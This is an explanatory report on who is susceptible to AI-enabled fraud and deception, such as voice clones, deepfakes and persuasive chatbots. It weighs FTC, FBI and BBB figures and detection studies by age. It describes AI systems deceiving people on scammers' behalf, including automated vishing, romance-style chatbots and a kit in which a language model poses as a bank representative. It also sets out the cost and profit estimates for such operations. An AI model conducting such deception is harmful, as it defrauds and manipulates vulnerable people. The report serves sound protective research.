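# Who is most susceptible to AI-generated deception, and whether inoculation helps

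## What it means to be susceptible to AI-generated deception

AI-generated deception means misleading a person with content that an AI system made or a conversation that it conducts. Criminals use it to steal money and passwords, and others use it to sway opinions or cause alarm. It is uncertain how much ordinary fraud now depends on it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that scammers took roughly $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025. About 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake, but the true share may be higher because victims do not always notice when AI is used.

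"Susceptible" can describe people who receive many scam calls, people who cannot hear that a voice is synthetic, people who believe what the voice tells them, or people who end up paying. These may be different people. Many policymakers and some researchers consider older adults the most vulnerable to fraud, but Button, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Extended editorial*, call this "not so clear cut". This is partly because the answer depends on which meaning of "susceptible" is used. How well a form of protection works also depends on the meaning. The best-known way to prepare people is inoculation, which means warning them of a coming attempt to mislead them and showing them a weakened, refuted example of it.

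### Voices, images and chatbots

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Arshad describes Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, who answered a call from an unknown number in May. A man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like her daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours, while her daughter was at work, and wired $5,400 to Mexico.

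A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that passes for a genuine one. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes one posted after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, an AI-generated picture that showed severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, halted trains until it could carry out safety inspections, and 32 services ran late.

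A persuasive chatbot is a conversational AI system that someone has instructed or trained to change a user's beliefs or behaviour. A political campaign might use one to persuade undecided voters. A criminal might use one to play the suitor in a romance scam, which already depends on long, patient correspondence. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) describes a Washington woman in her 70s who lost $63,000 to someone posing as Elon Musk and seemed to believe that they were a couple. Novak does not suggest that a machine wrote those messages, but a chatbot could write similar ones. Persuasion and deception only partly overlap. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with true statements has not deceived them, and a user who knows they are talking to a machine may still come away with a false belief.

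A scammer in late 2026 needs little skill and very little audio to clone a voice. The security company McAfee says three seconds of speech are enough for a clone with an 85% match to the speaker, though McAfee sells protection against scams and a match score doesn't measure how many listeners are fooled. When the non-profit Consumer Reports assessed six popular cloning products in March 2025, four let its researchers copy a voice from public recordings, with no check on consent beyond a box to tick. A deepfake researcher quoted by Arshad says voice cloning has passed the "indistinguishable threshold", but this doesn't establish how often listeners fail in controlled tests. Chatbots write fluently in the major languages, talk aloud in real time and can sustain long conversations, and the strongest also work as agents that complete tasks of many hours on their own. *Eroding the Truth-Default*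 (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) tested much older models, including GPT-4 and others from 2023 and 2024. It collected 918 judgments of short news texts from 154 people and found no significant difference between the average ratings of human and machine writing. The sample is small, but models have improved a great deal since.

### From exposure to loss

A successful scam has four stages: exposure, belief, compliance and loss. The target encounters the deceptive content, believes it, and then does what the deceiver asks, such as paying, clicking or giving a password. The size of the loss depends on how much the target owns as well as on what the target does.

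Del Mastro went through every step in a morning, but a step can be skipped or the sequence can stop early. Network Rail did not need to believe the bridge was broken to stop the trains, because a modest chance that the picture was genuine would have been reason enough. A person may also believe a caller completely and lose nothing because the bank blocks the transfer.

Exposure causes the most confusion, since hardly anyone measures it. Suppose people in one group each encounter ten scams a year and fall for 1% of them, while people in another group encounter two and fall for 4%. The second group is four times as likely to fall for a given scam. Yet the first group has more victims over a year, ten per hundred people against eight, so a count of victims alone would wrongly suggest that the first group is more gullible.

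Older Americans appear to do best at one link, how often people lose money to fraud, and worst at another, how much they lose. *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) analyzes fraud complaints that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collected from the public and other bodies. It reports that in 2024, after adjusting for the size of each age group, people aged 60 and over reported losing money at lower rates than younger adults. They also filed far more reports of frauds they had spotted without losing money. But those who did lose money lost more, with a median loss of $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over, the highest of any age group.

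Part of that gap probably reflects wealth rather than judgement, since older people tend to have more to lose. Novak notes that Americans between 62 and 80 hold about half of the nation's wealth. Complaints are also a poor sample of fraud, because most victims never file one, and people who like to report attempted scams will appear in the records as people who resist them. The FTC's figures also can't isolate AI, as its latest report, from October 2026, has no data on scams that used it.

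A second set of complaints shows that such rankings can change with the measure and the year. The BBB Institute, the educational foundation of the North American Better Business Bureaus, runs a public website for reporting scams and scores each type of scam on exposure, "susceptibility" and monetary loss. It defines susceptibility as the percentage of reports that include a loss, so the measure doesn't separate believing a scam from complying with it, and it covers only people who chose to report. In the BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026), people aged 25 to 34 had the lowest share of reports with a loss, 36.6%, but the joint-highest median loss, $100. People over 65 had the highest share, 43.2%, although a year earlier they had the lowest of any age group.

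A sudden change in old people themselves is unlikely to explain that reversal, because the share of over-60s' reports to the FTC that involved a loss hardly moved. It was 26.0% in 2024 and about 26.2% in 2025, calculated from the counts in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). A change in who reported to the BBB, or in which scams they reported, seems likelier. The share of reports that involve a loss varies greatly with the kind of scam. Among the BBB's 2025 reports, 89.3% of those about online purchases involved a loss, with a median of $68, against 13.3% of those about fake jobs, with a median of $1,000. Presumably few people recognise a fake shop until they have paid it, whereas many recognise a fake job offer when the text message arrives. A group that shops online a lot will therefore look "susceptible" in such data even if its members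 are no worse than anyone else at spotting a lie.

### Why people believe by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people assume others are honest until something gives them a reason for doubt. Usually it does not occur to them that a message might be false. Levine considers this habit sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and communication could not work without such trust, but it leaves people vulnerable to the occasional liar.

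Levine calls the events that end the default "triggers", and a good fake can work by counteracting one. In 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, suspected that a message was a phishing attempt. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call in which he saw and heard what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues he recognised. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, and he paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. A warning to be suspicious might have done little, because he already was; he lacked a way to check the request that did not depend on faces and voices.

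Levine based the theory on lies between humans, as he explains in *When to believe lies*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas. Extending it to synthetic speech and text is natural for a cloned voice, where the listener thinks a human is talking, but less obvious for a chatbot that is openly a machine.

### Telling fakes apart, and calling more things fake

Someone who has just heard about voice cloning will probably flag more fakes than before. They may have become better at telling synthetic speech from genuine speech, or they may simply be calling more voices fake, genuine or not. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these two effects.

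It starts from a pair of rates. When the task is to find fakes, a hit is a fake that the listener calls fake, and a false alarm is a genuine item that the listener calls fake. Discrimination, the ability to tell fake from genuine, is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

and response bias, the general leaning towards one answer or the other, is the criterion

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

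The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means the listener labels genuine and fake items "fake" equally often, which is no better than guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. The value of c is negative if the listener leans towards answering "fake" and positive if they lean towards "real". Levine's truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than not, would appear as a positive c.

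A hypothetical listener hears equal numbers of cloned and genuine voices, first without preparation and then after a warning about voice clones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake (hits) | 60% | 80% |
| Genuine voices called fake (false alarms) | 40% | 63% |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| c | 0 | −0.59 |
| All answers correct | 60% | 58.5% |

Before the warning, the listener calls 60% of fakes and 40% of real recordings fake. The difference between z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.40) = −0.253 gives a d′ of about 0.51, and their sum is zero, so there is no bias. After the warning, the rates are 80% and 63%. The difference between z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.63) = 0.332 is still about 0.51, but the bias, which is minus half their sum, is now about −0.59, toward calling recordings fake. The listener catches a third more fakes, so the warning would appear to work in an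 experiment that played only fakes, but the listener is no better at telling fakes from real recordings.

The harm done by such a shift depends on how rare fakes are. If ten calls in a thousand used a cloned voice, a listener given the same warning would catch eight of them instead of six, but would wrongly doubt about 624 genuine calls instead of 396. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the listener does with the doubt. Hanging up and ringing a relative back on a known number takes a minute, and a missed clone may cost thousands of dollars, so a person could reasonably accept many false alarms. Refusing to believe genuine news footage or a real call from a hospital is a more serious error. A shift in c can be worth having, but it changes which mistakes people make without improving their ability to tell real from fake.

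Both patterns appear in experiments with images. Kamali and colleagues describe earlier work in which training raised people's accuracy on artificial faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. By contrast, after their own half-hour course for 32 US intelligence analysts, the analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while c changed by only −0.12, which could be due to chance.

Discrimination is a limited measure of susceptibility because recognizing that a machine made something is different from judging whether it is true. Loth and colleagues had participants rate the two on separate scales for that reason. A reader can correctly identify a text as machine-written and still believe it, or mistake it for human work and reject it. With a voice clone, the two judgments are nearly the same, since the lie is mostly about who is speaking. With a persuasive chatbot they differ, and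 if the user knows from the start that a machine is talking, d′ can't measure susceptibility. Researchers have to ask what the user believes before and after the conversation.

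## Age and losing money to AI-assisted scams

The FBI counted complaints about AI-related crime for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is a website where the public reports online crime and the resulting losses. In 2025, it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with total losses of $893.3 million. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of those complaints (14%) and lost $352.5 million (39% of the total losses). Their mean loss was about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else, including complainants who gave no age.

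In these figures, older people lose a lot per complaint but file relatively few complaints. They filed a smaller share of the AI-related complaints than of all complaints to the FBI, where their share was 20%. About 1.6% of complaints from people over 60 mentioned AI, compared with 2.4% of everyone else's and 2.7% of those from people under 18. Scammers may use AI less on older people, or older people may be less likely to notice it, and complaint data can't distinguish between the two.

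### Where the money went

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71% of recorded AI-related losses, from 4,356 complaints. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of differently worded conversations and to fake videos of celebrities or executives endorsing a scheme. "Distress" scams, like the call Deborah Del Mastro received, cost victims just over $5 million, less than 1% of the total. In these scams, a caller poses as a relative in trouble and may use a cloned voice, though the FBI's wording leaves it unclear whether all of the $5 million involved cloning.

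Investment fraud costs older victims far more than other kinds of fraud do. People over 60 filed 23% of all investment fraud complaints, with or without AI, but bore 41% of the losses, about $208,000 per complaint. Their share of AI-related losses was similar, at 39%. The large gap in mean losses between age groups may therefore reflect the nature of investment fraud more than how older people respond to synthetic voices or chatbots.

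The FBI also gives losses by age for all its complaints, AI-related or not. The means in the last column are calculated from its totals.

| Age of complainant | Complaints | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67.1 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563.1 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $18,000 |
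| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People over 60 filed the most complaints, but their age band has no upper limit, while most of the others cover ten years. The mean loss rises with each age band, and the last rise is proportionally the smallest. This steady climb from the twenties onwards looks more like the growth of savings. If failing judgment in old age were the main cause of large losses, we would expect a jump late in life. There could still be such a jump within the top band, which groups people of 60 with people of 90, and the FTC's median losses were higher for people over 80 than for the over-60s as a whole.

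About 6% of complainants over 60 (12,444 people) lost more than $100,000 each, which raises the mean loss for that age group. The typical loss is far smaller, as the FTC's median of $900 suggests.

The number of complaints from people over 60 rose by 37% between 2024 and 2025, and their losses rose by 59%. Deltaplex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025* mistakenly gives 37% as the rise in losses. Nearly half of the additional complaints were about phishing and spoofing, where a criminal poses as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or other information. These complaints involved little money, and almost three-fifths of the additional losses came from investment fraud. The FBI has no AI count for 2024, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of either rise is due to AI.

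### What complaints leave out

AARP, an American advocacy group for older people, notes that fraud often goes unreported. If older people were more reluctant than younger ones to report a loss, the FBI's figures would understate their share. But their readiness to report scams that cost them nothing could inflate their share of complaints.

Victims who do complain may not know that AI was involved. The FBI reports that investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total and that AI-related complaints covered only a fraction of it. It takes this as a sign that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That is plausible, but much of the fraud may not have used AI. The FBI's count could also be too high, because it includes complaints "reporting AI-related information", which is a looser test than whether AI was used to deceive the victim. Someone who invested in a fake AI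 trading product could presumably be counted even if a person wrote every message.

Criminals also choose whom to approach. According to the FBI, as reported in Entrepreneur magazine, older people attract scammers because they tend to have more money and may be more willing to talk to strangers. Only the second reason concerns how a person responds to a scam.

The mix of scams also differs by age. People over 60 filed about 45% of the FBI's complaints about fake technical support and 44% of those about romance and similar confidence scams, but only 12% of those about fake jobs and 10% of those about extortion. Few retired people are looking for work, so the low figure for fake jobs probably reflects lower exposure. The high figure for technical support is harder to interpret, because scammers may call older people more often or older people may be less sure what has gone wrong with their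 computers.

Money is a particularly poor measure of harm to the young. People under 18 filed 355 AI-related complaints with losses of $126,391, about $356 each. But across all their complaints, whether or not AI was involved, they reported extortion most often. Much of it is sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. People under 20 filed 11,316 sextortion complaints and lost $1.3 million, while people over 60 filed 6,121 and lost $14.9 million. People in their twenties filed the most, 22,061. A ranking by money would put the oldest group first, although teenagers reported the crime almost twice as often, and many of them presumably had little money and could only send more images.

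Extortion was the second most common crime among complaints that mentioned AI, with 1,764 cases and losses of only $2.9 million. A criminal who can make a convincing fake nude doesn't need to obtain a real one. The victim may know the picture is fake and pay anyway, because it could still humiliate them.

### How common fraud is at different ages

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who never report being defrauded. For *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,764 people aged 18 to 25 about eleven kinds of fraud, including callers posing as relatives and fake kidnappings. In the previous five years, 47.6% had lost money to at least one kind, 26.9% had encountered fraud without losing money, and 25.5% had encountered none. Nearly two-thirds of those who had encountered fraud had lost money at least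 once.

The researchers recruited through advertisements on Dcard, a social media platform popular with young Taiwanese, and people who had been defrauded may have been more likely to click. The eleven kinds of fraud also include paying for goods that never arrive, which requires no elaborate deception. Scammers also target Taiwan unusually heavily. According to a report that Yeh and colleagues cite, two-thirds of people there encounter at least one attempt a month. The 47.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for young adults in general, but it does show that confident internet users can lose money to fraud on a large scale.

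The University of Michigan's Health and Retirement Study has surveyed Americans in their fifties and older every two years since 1992. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.0% of respondents in 2008 said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years, compared with 10.2% in 2022. Nearly all of that period came before cheap voice clones and capable chatbots, so AI can't explain much of the rise. An increase in fraud attempts seems a likelier explanation than a sudden decline in older people's judgment.

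The American figure of 10.2% and Taiwan's 47.6% both cover five years, but they aren't comparable because the questions differed. The American survey had a single yes-or-no question about fraud, which didn't specify whether an unsuccessful attempt counted. The Taiwanese survey had a separate description of each kind of fraud, which helps people remember, followed by a question about whether they had lost money. These differences in wording could produce a large gap between two groups with identical experiences. The FTC's lower loss rate for people over 60 is a better comparison, though it depends on who reports fraud.

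Leguizamon and colleagues also tested whether anything measured in 2018 predicted fraud reported in 2022. This is more informative than comparing victims with non-victims afterwards, since losing money may change how people see themselves. The predictor was a six-question scale of perceived financial vulnerability, which covered people's awareness of their finances and their psychological vulnerability over money. Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of later fraud by 62%. Of the people with low scores, 1.9% reported fraud, compared with 12.5% of those with high scores. Age, sex, race, education and income didn't predict later fraud.

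The finding on age is weaker than it sounds because the analysis had 304 people and only 19 cases of fraud. The estimated odds ratio for each extra year of age was 1.01, or almost no change, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.07. Over ten years, that interval runs from a fall of about a third in the odds of fraud to nearly a doubling. The study also included too few young adults to compare with older ones. The results don't support the idea that risk climbs steeply after 60, but they can't rule out a moderate rise.

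The vulnerability scale has limits as a way to find future victims. Of the 96 people in the highest-scoring group, only 12 later reported fraud. A bank or doctor could use such a score to decide whom to talk to first, but most of the people it flagged would not go on to report fraud.

### Complying with an AI caller

None of these records show how people respond when the caller is a machine. The largest experiment on that question is *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), which studied phishing by telephone, or "vishing". The researchers recruited 4,100 US adults to represent the country's adult internet users and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each person heard a recording or read a transcript of a call and rated the caller. The scam scripts involved a Mastercard account problem, a Gmail account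 problem, a donation request, a call about the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. The voices came from six AI systems and, for comparison, human callers.

Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply with the AI caller's request. Pleas on someone's behalf worked much better than warnings about an account. The compliance rate was highest, at 36.1%, for the script that used a cloned voice to imitate a sister in distress, compared with roughly 10% for the Mastercard script. The odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for the sister script as for the Mastercard script, and about three times as high for the donation and grandmother scripts. The Gmail script did no better than the Mastercard one.

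The script seems to have mattered more than how human the voice sounded. A human caller asking for a donation reached 32.6% compliance, not far below the cloned sister. Across the study, participants' ratings of the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human the voice sounded, whether they thought the caller was a person or a machine. This result is somewhat circular, since people inclined to say yes will probably also rate the caller as persuasive. Ratings of persuasiveness, trustworthiness and humanness also rose and fell together. The differences between scripts are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the scripts at random.

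Participants correctly identified AI callers 70.3% of the time, but mostly because they tended to suspect that any voice was AI. They correctly identified human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the condition. If every other answer meant "AI", they wrongly called 54% to 76% of the human voices artificial. Those rates give a d′ between about −0.2 and 0.4, so discrimination was poor at best, and a criterion between about −0.3 and −0.6, which shows a clear leaning towards "AI".

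People who never used AI reportedly detected AI voices 54.4% of the time, and frequent users 51.2%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the finding that participants identified even Sesame, the hardest system to detect, as AI 66.3% of the time. Both groups could score below 66.3% only if occasional users did far better, which seems unlikely. The lower figures probably include responses to transcripts or human voices. They suggest that using AI gives little protection, but they can't be used as detection rates for AI voices.

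The compliance figures measure stated willingness, and they count "unsure" together with "yes". Participants didn't have to act on their answers and lost no money, which might push the figures up. The figures might also be too low, because a recording can't answer questions, keep a frightened person on the line or adapt when someone hesitates. Participants presumably also had to imagine that the cloned voice was their own sister's, so the experiment left out much of what makes a clone frightening. Real compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 36%. The rates also combine adults of all ages, so they don't show whether older people are more likely to comply.

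*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) used live calls instead. An AI called 240 people, who didn't know that the caller was a machine or the purpose of the call, and the researchers observed what they disclosed. This comes closer to measuring compliance, because the participants had to hold a conversation and decide what to say. But for ethical reasons the information was fictitious, so they lost nothing by disclosing it.

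### The economics of automated calls

Scam calls can be profitable even if few people comply, as long as the calls are cheap enough. Heiding and colleagues estimated that a scam operation with human callers on US wages would lose about $27 an hour. With three of the AI systems (ElevenLabs, Gemini and Sesame), it would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, but with the other three it would still lose money. They estimated that the software would cost about $16,120 to build, based on 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. Recovering that cost would take 226 days of continuous calling with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame.

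The payback times are for a single line running day and night, but software can place many calls at once. With a hundred lines and the same profit on each, the 226 days would shrink to a little over two. Criminals may also be able to buy access to an existing system instead of paying to develop one. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (September 2026) describes a criminal service called Balonx, which the security company Group-IB had investigated. In one of its modules, a language model conducts the whole call as "Carolina", a fictitious bank representative. KnowBe4 sells security training and so has an interest in the threat, but the estimate of development costs still looks high for anyone who can buy access to such a service.

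The comparison with human callers probably overstates the savings from AI, because few scam operations pay US wages. The FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia run much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. These groups save less by automating, though software can still handle more conversations and languages than a captive workforce.

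Cheap automated calls could also change which age groups are exposed to scams. Scammers who call by hand have reason to concentrate on people with savings, who are often older. When each extra call costs almost nothing, they have less reason to leave anyone out. Exposure would then rise at every age, perhaps most among people scammers previously considered too poor to target. Older people would still offer the largest payouts, so criminals might use automated calls for everyone and save human callers for the wealthy. No data yet show how targeting is changing.

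### Older people and AI-written emails

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested how older people respond to AI-written scams. They recruited 108 volunteers for a behavioural study about emails from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They sent each volunteer one to three AI-written phishing messages, including one that offered free coffee at a charity event, and recorded who opened the links. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

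The study had only 108 participants, so the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The rate per message is lower, since 12 of the 268 emails succeeded. Heiding and Lermen argue that knowing about the study and getting several messages within days may have made people more careful than usual. Members of a computer club may also be better with email than most people their age, which would also lower the rate.

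Clicking a link also doesn't mean losing money. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", but nobody gave a password or paid anything, and some might have stopped at the next page. One of them, a retired physician of 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. His case suggests that a click in the experiment can reflect vulnerability to real scams.

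The study shows that a modest share of older volunteers will click on links in AI-written messages, even when they know they are being studied. It is sometimes taken as evidence that older people are especially vulnerable to AI, but it had no younger group for comparison. It also didn't send the volunteers any emails written by humans, so it doesn't show that AI made the messages more effective.

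### Cognitive decline, judgment and isolation

Some laboratory work does find that age matters. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, linked greater susceptibility to phishing with older age, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and weaker working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). These risks appear to add to one another. An average difference between old and young could therefore come largely from a minority of older people whose memory or thinking has begun to fail, while many others their age are no easier to fool than before.

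Tests of practical judgment point in a similar direction. In *Practical judgment in aging*, Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues (2026) studied 93 people aged 60 to 90 in Omaha, Nebraska. Thirty had no cognitive problems, and 33 had "subjective cognitive decline", a decline that they or people close to them had noticed but standard tests didn't detect. The other 30 had mild cognitive impairment, which shows on tests but is less severe than dementia. Participants explained how they would handle everyday problems, such as a medical or financial decision, and the researchers scored their answers out of 45. The unimpaired group averaged 37.3, and the group with mild impairment averaged 34.4.

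The researchers also asked a relative, friend or carer of each participant whether the participant had fallen for a scam, or come close, since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. People who scored better on the judgment test were less likely to have done so, though the correlation was modest (about 0.28). The correlation was stronger (about 0.49) when the relative, friend or carer's rating of the participant's judgment was used instead of the test score. Part of that difference may be because the same person both rated the participant's judgment and reported the scam, and knowing about the scam probably lowered the rating.

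Asking older people about their own susceptibility worked badly. The three groups scored about the same on a short questionnaire about habits such as staying on the phone with telemarketers, and people who did better on the judgment test reported slightly more susceptibility. They may have been more honest or more aware of their habits, or the questionnaire may be a poor one. In either case, it's risky to rank people's susceptibility by what they say about themselves.

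Sergeyev and colleagues suggest that vulnerability may rise and then fall as cognition declines. People with intact judgment can often see through a scam. People with advanced dementia may have little contact with strangers and no control over their money, so few scams reach them. The most vulnerable would be people in between, who still answer the phone and manage their own accounts but have begun to lose their judgment. This fits the distinction between exposure and compliance, because exposure can fall while compliance rises. The evidence for this pattern is thin. Relatives and friends rated people with subjective decline as more open to exploitation than unimpaired people, but the study included nobody with dementia, so it couldn't show whether vulnerability later falls.

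Weaker memory and self-control are also linked to fraud losses among young people, as we would expect if they explain much of the risk. Among people aged 18 to 25 in the Taiwanese survey, those who had lost money to fraud reported worse working memory and more trouble restraining their impulses than those who hadn't. They were also more likely to report diagnosed or suspected attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The survey relied on self-reports rather than tests, and people who have just lost money may judge themselves harshly. Still, old age can't explain an association in this age group. Yeh and colleagues also found that people who had encountered fraud without losing money reported worse working memory than those who had encountered none, so the same traits may affect exposure as well as loss.

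Isolation is another possible explanation, especially for scams that take weeks. Someone who lives alone has nobody at home to ask whether a message sounds right, and may value a stranger's attention for its own sake. A persuasive chatbot could offer the same kind of company as the false Elon Musk, at any hour. Leguizamon and colleagues cite earlier research linking isolation to perceived financial vulnerability, and another study in which depressive symptoms predicted being defrauded over the following four years. More education also predicted being defrauded in that study, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that victims are simply people who know too little.

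The most isolated people are hard to study. Participants in the Omaha study needed a relative, friend or carer who had been in touch at least weekly for two years, because that person had to answer half the questions. The study therefore excluded older people who have no one to consult when a scammer calls.

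## Age and the ability to tell synthetic voices and faces from real ones

Laboratory tests isolate the ability to notice a fake, which figures on lost money can't do. Researchers mix genuine voices or faces with synthetic ones and ask people which are which. Older people do worse in several of these tests, though adults of every age find some fakes, especially voice clones, very hard to spot.

### How well adults do in general

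Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs that matched a clone with the real speaker, compared with 100% for two genuine recordings of one speaker and 11% for recordings of two people with similar voices. In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard single recordings and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the genuine voices.

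The 80% figure is closer to the situation of a parent on the phone, who is trying to tell whether the caller is their daughter. The 61% figure applies to someone who already suspects the voice is synthetic.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found clones harder still to detect. They compared two kinds of synthetic voice with the same 40 genuine recordings. Fifty listeners heard generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular, and called 41% of them human, compared with 81% of the genuine ones. Another fifty heard clones and called 58% of them human, compared with 62% of the genuine ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each clone was made from about four minutes of the speaker's speech, and Lavan said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that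 making them took "almost no money".

The genuine recordings sounded less human when played alongside good clones, so the percentage of real voices that people accept as real depends partly on what else they have just heard. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and background noise from every recording, including the genuine ones, which may have taken away clues that listeners would have in raw audio.

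*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study, a public online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems and from real speakers. It also compares the results with those of a similar game from 2021. The table uses d′ to compare these experiments on a common scale. The d′ values for Lavan and colleagues are averages of their listeners' scores, and the others are calculated from the overall percentages.

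| Synthetic voices | Fakes called fake | Genuine voices called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Clones, Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Generic voices, Lavan and colleagues | 59% | 19% | 1.3 |
| 13 systems, 2021 game, Müller and Choong | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| 138 systems, 2026 game, Müller and Choong | 71% | 36% | 0.9 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of genuine speech but no worse at hearing synthetic speech. By their figures, though, people also seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. If listeners had only become readier to answer "fake", they would have caught more fakes too, about 80% by the formula for d′, but they caught 71%. The two games also used different fakes. People recognised only 61% of the clips from commercial systems, which are among the easiest for a criminal to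 use.

Average accuracy is lower in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Overall accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy for audio was 62%. A newer meta-analysis of only still images of faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), pooled 36 studies and found an accuracy of 56.1%, with higher accuracy on real faces than on fake ones.

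Results vary widely around both averages. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a study of 50,444 people who recognised 76% of synthetic pictures and 74% of authentic ones. At the low end, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 16% for recordings that mixed genuine and synthetic speech. Much of this variation depends on which fakes the researchers chose, so an average of 55% or 56% is a poor predictor of how well anyone would detect a particular fake.

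### Voices

The most careful work on age and synthetic speech is Herrmann and Cui's *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (2025). In their first experiment, 58 people aged 22 to 38 and 60 people aged 54 to 79 listened to sentences from ten human speakers and ten voices from Google's WaveNet speech system. After each sentence, they typed it out and then said whether the voice was human or computer-generated. The researchers counted only judgments of sentences the participant had typed perfectly, so trouble making out the words can't explain the results.

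The older group had a lower d′. They called WaveNet voices human more often than the younger group did, while the two groups judged human voices about the same. This pattern doesn't fit the common idea that older people are simply more trusting, because a more trusting listener would accept more voices of both kinds.

High-frequency hearing loss does not seem to explain why older people are worse than younger people at telling synthetic voices from real ones. It was a plausible explanation because ageing ears usually lose high frequencies first, and synthetic speech seems to have less detail there. Herrmann and Cui tested it by removing the sound above about 4 kHz for roughly half the participants. If younger listeners had been relying on high-frequency detail, their performance should have dropped towards that of older listeners, but filtering had no reliable effect on d′ in either group.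 Traditional phone lines cut off similar frequencies, so the age gap may well persist on calls. Forgetting the voice while typing the sentence was not the reason either, since a follow-up found the same gap among 53 new participants who judged the voice before typing.

The second experiment looked at prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. Herrmann and Cui again had people judge human and WaveNet voices, this time 75 younger and 86 older listeners. They also heard an actress say neutral words in seven emotional tones, such as anger, fear and pleasant surprise, and named the emotion. The older group did worse on both tasks. The gap in d′ was about one standard deviation, which would put the average older listener below roughly five-sixths of the younger ones. People who were better at naming emotions were also better at spotting synthetic speech, both within each age group and across the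 whole sample.

Weaker processing of prosody is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is correlational, and naming one of seven emotions also takes attention and memory. Age still predicted worse detection after the researchers accounted for emotion recognition, so something else must contribute.

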